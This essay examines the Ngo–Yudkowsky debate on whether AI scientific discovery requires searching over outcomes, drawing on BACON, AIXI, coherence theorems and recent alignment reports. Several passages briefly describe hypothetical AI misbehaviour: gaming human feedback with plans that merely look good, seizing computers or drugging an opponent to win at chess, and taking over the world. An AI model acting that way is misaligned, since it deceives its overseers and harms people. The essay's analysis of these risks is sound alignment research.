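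That dispute was about the speed of progress, but Ngo also made two points that bear on science and goals. One was that human ancestors spent their days surviving. The other was that genes carry so little information that each person has to relearn most of what their parents knew, which he thought had made humans better at novel tasks and "more agentic". Yudkowsky agreed with both points. They help explain why science and the pursuit of goals go together in humans, but they need not apply to a neural network, whose developers choose what it practises. Somebody who had assumed that the two go together in any possible mind would have less reason to think so after learning this.

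Ngo also identified a bias in the opposite direction from the one in the watch analogy. People who don't know how various human abilities work, he said, tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky conceded this immediately. If you didn't know that seeing and hearing use different organs and brain areas, he said, you would be much more likely to assume that anything with a mind must do both.

The history of AI contains examples of this lumping. Yudkowsky told Ngo that many people had expected the board game Go to need deeper thought than chess. He thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, probably did think more deeply than IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, but not by as much as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought would be needed. Once researchers learned how to make a machine play well, an ability that had looked like part of general intelligence turned out to be separable from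 most of the rest. Driving surprised people in the other direction. It had seemed ideal for machine learning, but shallow methods failed on the last 0.1% of road conditions.

GPT-3 was a real mechanism that, for Ngo, made some abilities look more connected and others less. Yudkowsky had once argued against the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that an AI would need separate training in a great many areas. GPT-3 learned a wide range of tasks from predicting text, with a simpler design and more carry-over between tasks than even Yudkowsky had predicted. Ngo agreed that this supported Yudkowsky over Hanson. But he also took GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky's other claim, that reasoning is closely tied to pursuing results in the world, because it could reason a little while doing very little to pursue results.

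The exercise also favours models that are easy to imagine in detail. Textbooks describe search methods and rules for choosing actions step by step. Nobody can describe a large trained network that way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. Somebody who imagines a detailed model of intelligence will therefore probably imagine one that generates options and scores them, so it is no surprise if every model they try involves search. Starting from models that researchers have proposed, including some that the person wouldn't have thought of, would correct for this.

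### Four models of how discoveries happen

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs in the 1950s, thought of solving a problem as finding a route through a maze of possible situations. The solver has a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps. There are usually far too many routes to try them all, so the solver uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking promising steps. Their General Problem Solver compared the present situation with the goal, found an important difference between the two and looked for a step that would reduce it. If it couldn't take that step yet, making the step possible became a new goal. In their everyday example, a father wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school. His car could reduce it, but the car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes his next goal.

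This is consequentialist planning in the strict sense, because the father chooses steps for what they would lead to. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow argued that scientists find laws through heuristic search too. Their program BACON looked for patterns in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. If some combination stayed constant, it reported a law.

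Suppose three idealised planets are at distances *D* of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun and take times *P* of 1, 8 and 27 to orbit it. Distance and time rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P* and gets 1, 0.5 and 0.33. These values fall as distance rises, so it multiplies them by *D* to get *D*²/*P*, which is 1, 2 and 3. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies the two to get *D*³/*P*². This equals 1 for all three planets, so BACON has found Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

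In this calculation, a trend in the numbers triggers a rule, and the rule produces the next formula. BACON never forecasts where each possible formula would lead in order to choose the best. It does search, but for a formula that fits the data, and it keeps the formula for that fit rather than for any effect on the world. Kepler also had to do much that the program did not. David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter complained in 1992 that BACON's makers had given it exactly the right quantities. People chose those quantities, and doing so may well have taken planning.

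The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a very different model in his 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He thought that all real gains in knowledge need a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the ones selected. He called variations "blind" if the thinker produces them without already knowing which will work, so they don't have to be random. Campbell accepted that experienced people guess far better than chance, but argued that their better guesses come from earlier rounds of blind trial and selection.

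On Campbell's account, a discovery is a variation that passes a test most others fail. Whether making a discovery involves planning depends on whether the test is real or imagined. A potter who tries many glazes and keeps the ones that don't crack is selecting by actual results, as evolution does, so she doesn't have to predict anything. Campbell thought that people can also run trials in imagination. A potter who imagines the glazes first and rejects those she expects to crack is comparing predicted results, even if the ideas came to her blindly.

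People can achieve a lot by trying things out in the real world. Ngo said in October that tinkering could get people better spears and ploughs, but never relativity. Yudkowsky said that steam engines needed more than tinkering, because they didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Yudkowsky's point fits James Watt better, since Watt measured quantities of heat in the 1760s while working out how to make the engine waste less steam. Tinkering can start a technology that theory later improves, at least where failed attempts are tolerable.

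Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker. It receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how those surroundings work, and discards each program that conflicts with what it has observed so far. A surviving program *h* that is ℓ(*h*) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*h*)), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. If R(π, *h*) is the total reward that a policy π would earn in the world that *h* describes, AIXI follows the policy for which this sum is largest:

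Σₕ 2^(−ℓ(*h*)) × R(π, *h*)

Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. It compares predicted results as thoroughly as anything could, and it acts on its own goal of collecting reward. But it never has to think of a new idea, because it starts with every hypothesis a computer could express. It makes a discovery when observations eliminate the rivals of a short program that predicts well.

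AIXI looks like the clearest case for the reader's conclusion, but it also shows how to separate learning from planning. Hutter built it by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. If you remove the choice of actions, you still have Solomonoff's predictor, which learns the laws behind a stream of data without choosing anything. This doesn't vindicate Ngo, for two reasons. The predictor can check every hypothesis only because it has unlimited computing power, whereas a real machine would have to decide which ones were worth testing. The predictor also learns only from the data it is given, while a scientist can choose experiments.

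Trained prediction is the model closest to the systems Ngo had in mind. Developers give a neural network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. They then adjust the network slightly so that it would have given the real continuation a higher probability, and repeat this an enormous number of times. To write something new, the network produces a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It might make a discovery by applying a method from one field to a problem in another in a way nobody had written down, and a person or a program would then have to check the result.

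Training a network like this certainly gives it habits, but doesn't determine whether it also compares predicted results. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an interaction among huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. But he also said that anyone hoping to save the world with a text predictor was "trying to get fully general AGI capabilities by predicting text" about deep reasoning. To predict the next line in a physicist's notebook, a network might have to work out what the physicist would decide to try, and reasoning as she does could be the most reliable way to do that.

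Ngo imagined developers training a network on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, though he admitted that one step seemed "quite magical" to him. Yudkowsky replied that if this worked, the training had probably taken the system beyond the point where it was safely shallow. This answer is risky for his case because it lets him explain any success by trained prediction as hidden depth. To avoid that, he would need a way to detect depth that doesn't depend on whether the system succeeds. He and Ngo had discussed one in September, which was to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails.

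The imaginary person with the four models can now reconsider two of her numbers. She put H at 0.95 under heuristic search, but BACON finds its law without comparing predicted results. She put it at 1.0 under ideal decision-making, but the part of AIXI that learns can learn without planning. If she lowers both figures to 0.5, because she no longer knows what these models imply about real machines, her average drops from 0.645 to 0.46, close to the 0.4 she started with. Like the first set, these numbers are only illustrative, but the size of the drop shows how much of the original result came from treating all search as planning.

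### Effort and flashes of insight

Ngo had answered Yudkowsky's question with two pictures of discovery, one of deliberate effort and one of flashes of insight. Newell and Simon's problem solver and AIXI are close to the picture of effort. Trained prediction and the part of Campbell's model where variations first appear are close to the picture of insight. BACON doesn't fit either picture well. It works methodically, but it responds to patterns and doesn't represent what a law would be useful for.

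Yudkowsky rejected the insight picture, arguing that such flashes come to people who were looking in nonrandom places. If they didn't plan where to look, they used intuition trained by past success and failure. He compared them to someone walking across a room, who doesn't plan each step but learned from falling over as a baby and descends from ancestors who didn't fall over too often. He also doubted that effort was a basic feature of minds, because a paperclip maximizer would be neither effortful nor effortless.

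Henri Poincaré's best-known story about his own work supports part of this. He had been working hard on a new family of mathematical functions when he left on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, thinking about something else, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had been using were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He checked the result when he got home. The idea came without effort, but years of mathematics had prepared him for it, and he worked deliberately before and after it came.

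Yudkowsky's reply establishes that past results shape insight, so insight is connected to consequences over a lifetime. But that makes insight a trained habit. It doesn't show that Poincaré was comparing the predicted results of several options as he got on the bus, and a baby who has learned to walk doesn't have to make such comparisons either. If a long enough history of success and failure can produce good insights, an AI might acquire its scientific intuition in training and use it without planning. Ngo's hope requires something like this, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't rule it out.

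Ngo responded with his own analogy, asking what insight would look like in physical activity, which evolution has optimised humans for much more strongly than science. A coach tells a player what to practise, but the player does almost all the work and updates their intuitions by practising. Earlier that day, Ngo had said that specialised instincts can achieve a lot, and that evolution could produce someone who would beat the mathematician John von Neumann at football without making them any more intelligent in general. If science were like this, the coach might need to plan, while the player would need only good habits. The coach could be a human scientist who decides what an AI should work on.

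Yudkowsky's own account of how people learn science partly resembles coaching. He told Ngo that students learn the real way of doing science through apprenticeship to a mentor, and that universities can't produce it just by spending money on classes and journals. We would expect this if much of a scientist's skill consists of habits that are hard to write down.

The analogy becomes weaker when the problem is new. A footballer takes thousands of shots in training and sees at once whether each one goes in, and the coach already knows what a good shot looks like. A scientist can train on solved problems, but when she works on an unsolved one, nobody can show her what a good approach looks like, and she may need years to find out whether hers was any good. Habits learned on old problems will help her to the extent that the new problem resembles them. Ngo said the discussion had become very abstract,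 and they moved on without settling how far such habits could help a scientist, or an AI, with new kinds of problems.

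## Why hard problems might force a search over outcomes

Yudkowsky thinks that a scientist has to search over outcomes when her trained habits aren't enough. His reasons, and those that other researchers have added, concern hard problems in general, so they would apply to running a company as much as to chemistry.

### Rules that multiply

In a conversation with Yudkowsky on 5 September, Ngo suggested that following rules might be as natural for a mind as pursuing results. Yudkowsky's first thought was that bureaucracies would then be much more efficient than they are. He asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He then argued that a rulebook for a complicated world would be unmanageably long. People who write regulations don't trust officials to reason honestly, so they do the reasoning in advance and have to foresee everything an official might run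 into.

A delivery driver's rulebook shows how fast the rules multiply. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions joined by 2,000 stretches of road. A book that gives the turn at every junction for every destination needs 1,000 × 999 entries, or about a million. If any one stretch may be closed, the book needs about 2 billion. If any two may be closed at once, there are about 2 million possible pairs and the book needs about 2 trillion entries. A navigation program that searches for a route when the driver asks needs only the map and a list of today's closures.

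Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett made a similar point in terms of computation in a 2024 report on why they expect advanced AI to be misaligned. Working out how to get past an obstacle takes computation, whether a system does it during training or in use. Far more obstacles are possible than any system will meet, so preparing for all of them would waste most of the computation. They added that nobody can list the obstacles in advance, and that a system with only stored answers can't deal with a new kind.

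But a neural network could learn to head roughly towards the destination and prefer main roads, which would work in most of the 2 trillion cases. It would fail when the best route breaks these rules, for example when the nearest bridge is shut and the driver has to start by driving away from the destination. With enough examples of closed bridges, it might learn to handle those cases too. Networks have learned to play strong chess without looking ahead during the game, and chess has vastly more than 2 trillion positions.

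The argument also leaves out how long a search can take. A rulebook takes up a great deal of memory, but a planner that considered 30 options at each of ten steps would have to compare 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. Practical planners therefore rely on heuristics or learned judgement. So a system that solves hard problems will probably combine stored patterns with some search, in proportions the argument doesn't establish.

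Yudkowsky described such a combination himself. Human mathematics, he said, is very much about goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A machine might do much of this by pattern recognition, like GPT-3, but he thought it would still need direction from something like the outer search in AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that combines a search with a trained network. He added that this outer search might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic might be much easier to build than one that was.

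Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, gave a reason to accept clumsy rules. He commented on the log that people who follow rules are easier to reason about and therefore to trust, and he thought that people rightly accept some loss of competence in return. Ngo agreed about trust, but he had already conceded that rules can't simply replace the pursuit of results. In original research, following rules might sacrifice all the competence the task requires.

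### Red cars and blue cars

On 8 September, Ngo asked why training should produce a powerful general searcher rather than some other system that scores equally well. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard developers optimise the system. Some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems. A system could have a separate solution for each one, but he thought training would usually find patterns that serve all of them before it found the separate solutions.

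This is the reasoning behind his red and blue cars. Developers might train an AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

Ngo objected that training may leave out skills it never rewards. His example was the AI that trains on short experiments and loses track over a month. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, researchers had trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and found it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a factor of a hundred either, though that would have surprised Ngo a little.

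An AI trained on eight-hour experiments, as in Ngo's example, would last a little over three days if it could work ten times longer, and about a month if it could work a hundred times longer. But remembering a long text is much simpler than keeping a research project on course, so Transformer-XL is only weak evidence about which factor to expect.

Ngo thought it even less likely that an AI would learn to model itself by accident. Nearly every organism has some built-in ability to do this, he said, but only because of strong pressure to have it. Yudkowsky separated two questions. One was whether an AI has to model itself to do science. The other was whether developers would have built an AI so close to modelling itself that it could start doing so by accident, especially if this helped even slightly with the task.

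Ngo proposed measuring the pressure by how much extra reward a system that designs nanotechnology would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though reactors never helped their ancestors have children. Ngo thought this happened only because genes carry so little information that people have to keep learning new goals in every generation. They didn't settle the point, but Ngo's measure is useful because it depends on the training task, which developers choose.

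Yudkowsky also considered an AI that builds nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities and no general ability to learn. He doubted that specialisation could go so far. Iron claws would be very useful to many animals, but no animal has evolved to look for iron ore and smelt it. Ngo replied that some things, such as spinning wheels, are easy for human engineers and very hard for evolution, and that people could fill in the gaps for a less general AI. The lack of iron claws is also weak evidence about AI because smelting could evolve only if nearly every small step towards it benefited the animal, whereas a developer can reward an AI for each step directly.

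Even if one method serves many subproblems, it doesn't have to be a search over outcomes. Long multiplication works for any pair of numbers, and a child can do it without comparing alternatives. The patterns that GPT-3 learned from text served a wide range of tasks, yet Yudkowsky himself called them shallow. The red car example is a good reason to expect abilities to spread further than developers intend, but not to expect that the ability that spreads will be a search over outcomes.

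### Apples, oranges and coherence

Yudkowsky bases this view partly on coherence, the property of choices that don't work against one another. He gave Ngo the example of someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. She has lost an apple and gained nothing. If she starts with 20 apples, she can repeat this 16 times before she has only four left, too few for another round.

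No sensible values for the fruit explain her trades. She gives five apples for two oranges, so an orange must be worth at least 2.5 apples to her. She also gives two oranges for four apples, so an orange must be worth at most 2 apples. Both can be true only if apples have zero or negative value to her.

A system that makes trades like these will do worse in training than one that doesn't, so training tends to remove such trades. Yudkowsky thought that once training has removed enough of them, the system's parts work together and the whole imperfectly maximises expected utility. He told Ngo that a dozen "mathematical spotlights" point at utility and that nobody has found a good alternative. He was referring to what people in this debate call coherence theorems.

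John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these in the 1940s. It concerns a person's preferences among lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with various probabilities. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
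- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same, and likewise for any other chance.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences meet these conditions, we can give every outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The apple trader violates transitivity, assuming she prefers five apples to four.

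The theorem applies to someone whose preferences already satisfy its assumptions. It doesn't prove that anyone else will lose apples. To show that, a defender needs a separate argument for each assumption, usually a series of trades that would leave a person who violates it worse off.

The theorem is also about choices, not how anyone arrives at them. Yudkowsky's own examples illustrate this. A cat walks across a room without tripping over itself. A long chain of arithmetic ends in a true statement about numbers, although no part of the brain checks each step against every number. He told Ngo that limited creatures can get many small things right locally, and that these can add up to overall coherence without any mechanism to enforce it. He meant this as a defence of the idea. But if getting small things right can produce coherent choices, coherent choices aren't evidence that a system compares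 predicted results when it chooses.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction after MIRI published the logs. He expected coherence mostly in systems that pursue results, but said either can occur without the other. For example, a system with enough resources might reach its goal while wasting many of them.

Rohin Shah had raised a more basic objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The apple trader also maximises utility if it values making that particular series of trades. Coherence alone therefore can't show that a system wants anything from the outside world.

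Someone convinced by the coherence argument can reply that we should count only utility functions over things like apples, or working nanomachines. By that standard, the trader is plainly wasting apples. This is fair, because nobody would employ a twitching robot as a scientist. But the goal then comes from the job people want done, not from the theorem. Shah thought there could be other reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as people wanting to build it.

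The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argued that none of the theorems people often cite proves that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. He argued that the claim fails for completeness.

Suppose a woman can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. Adding £20 to the mountain holiday doesn't settle it, so she isn't indifferent. An indifferent person would choose the mountains with the £20. She prefers the mountains with £20 to the mountains without it, but she doesn't rank either against the sea. She could apparently lose money by swapping the mountains with £20 for the sea, and then the sea for the mountains without the £20.

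Thornley answered that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has turned down the mountains with £20, she refuses the mountains without it. No utility function describes her preferences, yet nobody can lead her into a sure loss this way. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems similarly incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down.

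A defender of coherence can point out that avoiding losses isn't enough. On 14 September, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo try to find a way either to pump money out of an agent or to offer it money that it would pass up. Wentworth and David Lorell developed this kind of reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto.

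For example, suppose a coin toss will decide which of two swaps somebody offers the committee. One swap would give the first member 10 points and take 1 point from the second, and the other would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the swap that would hurt them, so the committee gets nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept either swap, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points. The committee therefore has a reason to fix a rate at which it trades one member's interests against the other's, which closes the gap.

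This reply gives a reason why gaps in an agent's preferences might tend to close, at least if the agent can foresee such swaps and commit to accepting them. An AI that never encounters them in training could keep its gaps. Even if its preferences became complete, it might act on them out of habit, without searching over outcomes. The coherence argument is therefore better evidence about how very capable systems will tend to behave than about whether they have to search.

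### How hard does the plan have to be?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger lies in how hard an AI has to work to find a plan. He said he could easily write a program that safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, because it would only have to print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A useful plan would have to be one that people couldn't find themselves. He thought an AI would have to understand many complicated things about the world and steer accurately through them to find such a plan.

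Raymond Arnold tried to explain this idea in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth. Arnold had thought the danger came from goal-seeking parts that might develop inside an AI during training. Wentworth asked him to forget about agents and imagine a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely it was to work. Most of the promising plans would involve pursuing results and acquiring resources. Most of those would do so in ways people would hate, because it takes far more information to specify what people value than to specify an effective way to get things done. Even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would have to find a good plan on this list.

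Arnold imagined a careful researcher who reads the oracle's plans and throws out the bad ones. He doubted she could always tell which were bad, and thought she would have to read a great many. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million would cure cancer, and that one in a thousand of those cures would be acceptable. If the oracle picked plans at random, she would have to read about a billion to find a good one.

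But an oracle wouldn't pick a plan at random. If developers trained it on medical research, its plans would probably look like medical research. Wentworth's list is frightening only if every plan of that familiar kind fails and the oracle has to search among much less familiar plans. Whether that is true of cancer depends on facts about the disease, which we can't learn by counting plans.

Ngo made a related objection in a comment on Arnold's essay. He replaced "cure cancer" with nine tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. Curing cancer was in the middle of the list. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and probably for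 the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. He asked what puts curing cancer on the dangerous side. He found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line separates tasks most people can do from tasks they can't do but Einstein can.

One reader suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both hard, but only founding a company requires much interaction with the world. Ngo said that this made sense but didn't establish where the danger begins, and asked why it shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. Another reader admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but offered an example that should lie beyond it. A special-purpose program might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but a company that has to sell a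 product against established competitors must outwit people, and an AI that can do that isn't far from being able to outwit people in general.

Other readers pointed out that a sufficiently powerful AI could be dangerous even if asked only to win at chess, because it might seize computers or drug its opponent. Ngo replied that a highly agentic AI would misbehave when given almost any task, so we learn little about the tasks from this example. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. He didn't expect an AI that did groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time, but he hoped it would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. Humans took over the world without having solved the Riemann hypothesis, so the reverse is possible.

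Gillen and Barnett made the most careful attempt, in their report, to explain what kind of difficulty might force a search over outcomes. They had in mind research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody knows the steps in advance, so developers can only specify the result they want, and the AI has to reach it despite varied and unfamiliar obstacles. Gillen and Barnett concluded that the AI's behaviour would be "approximately consequentialist". If it has overcome a hundred different obstacles on the way to the same result, we should expect it to overcome the next one of a similar kind.

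They also gave a definition. Let *a* stand for what the AI does early on, *s* for the state of the world later, and *g* for the goal. I(*a*; *g* | *s*) measures how much somebody who already knows *s* would learn about whether the AI achieved *g* by finding out *a*. A goal is consequentialist if this is close to zero:

I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≈ 0

For example, if a doctor's goal is for her patient to be free of cancer and otherwise well, we can tell whether she achieved it from the patient's health alone. Whether she kept to a constraint, such as never lying to the patient, depends on what she said and not on the patient's later health. Gillen and Barnett expected a powerful AI to have both goals and constraints, and they didn't claim that it would pursue results "by any means necessary".

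They treated this as a matter of degree. A walking robot might recover from a gentle push but not from a fall. They thought GPT-4 could look consequentialist on tasks close to its training data, but often not on unfamiliar ones.

Their definition is about which results satisfy a goal, and their argument from obstacles is about behaviour. A sufficiently robust trained habit could fit both. Only their argument about computation gives a reason to expect the AI to work out its strategies during use, and it has the same weakness as the driver's rulebook example, because a network may need far fewer patterns than there are obstacles.

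It is also unclear whether the AI has to be robust on its own. The Manhattan Project overcame its obstacles because many people noticed problems and changed what they were doing. Ngo's remark about people filling in the gaps applies here. A laboratory could be consequentialist in Gillen and Barnett's sense even if none of its machines were. However, relying on people in this way would probably slow the work down, and Gillen and Barnett were writing about AIs that speed up science dramatically.

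### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent needs a world model to pursue many goals flexibly, or whether it could learn to do so by trial and error alone. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that is good enough at this must have learned a world model.

In their setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. People can give it goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. For every goal up to a certain number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

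Their method is to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. An experimenter lets the robot choose whether to aim for the door opening at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times. The robot's first move must show which goal it chose. The experimenter then repeats the offer with 31, 32 and so on. If the robot chooses "more than" until the number reaches about 70 and then switches, the door must open about 70% of the time.

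The estimate improves as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal performance. The method doesn't work on an agent that is good only at immediate goals, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely.

According to the paper, a general agent's policy encodes "all the information required to simulate the environment". A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that can't see the full state of the world, and allows for randomness.

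The theorem suggests that a general agent trained by trial and error will still learn how the world works. It doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to compare options. An observer could infer facts about gravity by watching enough of a darts player's throws, even though the player doesn't simulate the dart's flight each time.

The theorem also doesn't show that science requires such an agent. It applies only to systems that already achieve a wide range of goals in their environment, and an AI that reads data and proposes hypotheses may not do that. Such an AI might still have an excellent world model and few aims of its own, as Ngo hoped.

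### Is expected utility a deep theory?

Yudkowsky's confidence that hard problems lead to search rests heavily on expected utility, which he regards as a general truth about effective minds. On 14 September, Ngo asked him which successful predictions supported this. Yudkowsky first mentioned the Apollo programme, since creatures that evolution had trained to run around the savannah also went to the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions that somebody had made using the theory. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had usually made them already from simpler ideas. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which gets no credit for predicting that people will enjoy sex because everybody already knew that.

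He did predict that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to decide how to use limited resources. This is a substantial prediction, but he and Ngo were arguing about whether it is true. Ngo thought that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody could yet check should help people understand something they could check.

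Wentworth later suggested a test using bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back, and it would waste energy if it did both at once. If expected utility applies, it should be possible to assign a value to each chemical so that the bacterium suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Wentworth said he hadn't seen any data on this, but he would count an exception as strong evidence against the theory if nobody could find a benefit to the cell. Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it. Even a successful test wouldn't settle whether hard problems require a search over outcomes, because evolution can give a bacterium efficient chemistry without the bacterium predicting anything.

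In the comments on the published log, Ngo said he thought expected utility was a well-defined theory only in "very limited artificial domains". Everybody agrees on the possible outcomes of a lottery with known prizes and odds, but with a person or a neural network, somebody has to decide what counts as an outcome before the theory can predict anything. Shah's twitching robot shows how much can depend on that decision. Ngo compared being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. He admitted he was exaggerating, and he thought there was something very important in the idea of consequentialism, but he wanted evidence that Yudkowsky had more than an evocative metaphor. Predictions made in advance were one of the best kinds of evidence he could think of.

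Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was judging expected utility by the wrong standard. We can fairly expect new predictions from Newton's theory of gravity because it is a claim about the world, but probability theory and calculus are a different kind of idea. It made sense to ask Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his particular equations described, but not to ask him to prove that calculus was powerful enough to deserve to describe them. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should likewise ask how we know that some particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction of expected utility.

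Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, because it was in Yudkowsky's head and not in his. For all he could tell, he was in the same position as someone listening to the financier George Soros explain what follows from his theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky is right that mathematics doesn't have to predict new planets to be worth using. But by his own standard, we can't use the mathematics to determine whether a working scientist resembles an expected-utility maximiser, or whether an AI trained to do her job would. We have to examine what the work involves.

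## Which parts of doing science need planning

A research project can involve finding patterns in existing data, forming hypotheses, proving theorems, choosing experiments, building instruments and choosing questions. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation of 4 October, Yudkowsky said that science has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it doesn't work unless all the pieces are there. If so, an AI could be good at most of this work and still not be a scientist. But people could do the deep steps and give the rest to machines, so it matters which steps need planning.

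### Why science worries Yudkowsky more than proof

A mathematician who proves a small theorem on the way to a larger one is planning, and so is a program that looks several steps ahead in a proof. But the outcomes they compare are only lines in a proof, and the rules of logic determine exactly what follows from each step, so neither needs any knowledge of the physical world. A program might not even have to look ahead, because checking a finished proof takes very little computation. The program could generate thousands of complete proofs from learned patterns and keep one that passes.

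On 5 September, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he considered scientific problems "significantly thornier" than this. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, while a computer can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one reason. In their next conversation, Ngo said such judging could go wrong because an AI trained on people's feedback about its plans may learn to produce plans that get good feedback instead of good plans.

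Yudkowsky's second reason was that a scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist would have to model the real world. His third was that doing science often means designing experiments, and the AI would have to look for ones whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis was true. This takes planning and an estimate of the value of information, meaning how much an observation is likely to improve later beliefs or decisions.

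Of the three reasons, only the third is that science needs planning. A program like BACON could propose a law, and an astronomer could judge it, without the program planning anything. The other two reasons concern what would happen if the AI did plan. If it knew about the real world and the people who judge its answers, it could make plans that involve them.

Ngo replied that modelling the real world comes in degrees. At one end, some physics equations are barely distinguishable from maths problems; at the other, humans have to move around in physical bodies. Yudkowsky thought that even mathematics, at least as humans do it, might require working out what is causing one's experiences. He would take this as a reason to worry more about mathematics rather than less about science.

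### Analysing someone else's data

Ngo then contrasted the sights and sounds an AI gets through a body it controls with a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He thought data closer to the collider results than to those sights and sounds might be enough to train an AI scientist, though he didn't claim that collider results alone would be.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that analysed only observations it had no part in causing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He called this a real structural step down from doing science or building a nanomachine. But he thought that training might still produce an active scientist if that were a simple way to do the analysis. He also couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only this ability.

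Such an AI would mainly look for patterns, perhaps by keeping formulas that fit the data, as BACON did. Its choice of formula can't affect the collisions, which have already happened. With limited computing time, the AI would also have to decide which formulas to try first. It could compare how promising they look or rely on habit, but either way the choice affects only its own calculations.

Forming a hypothesis also requires a kind of prediction. A physicist asks what the detector would have recorded if some new particle existed. Yudkowsky noted that people who find a problem with a theory also ask how they could repair it. They're pursuing a goal, a theory that fits the data, but they can reach it without doing anything to the collider.

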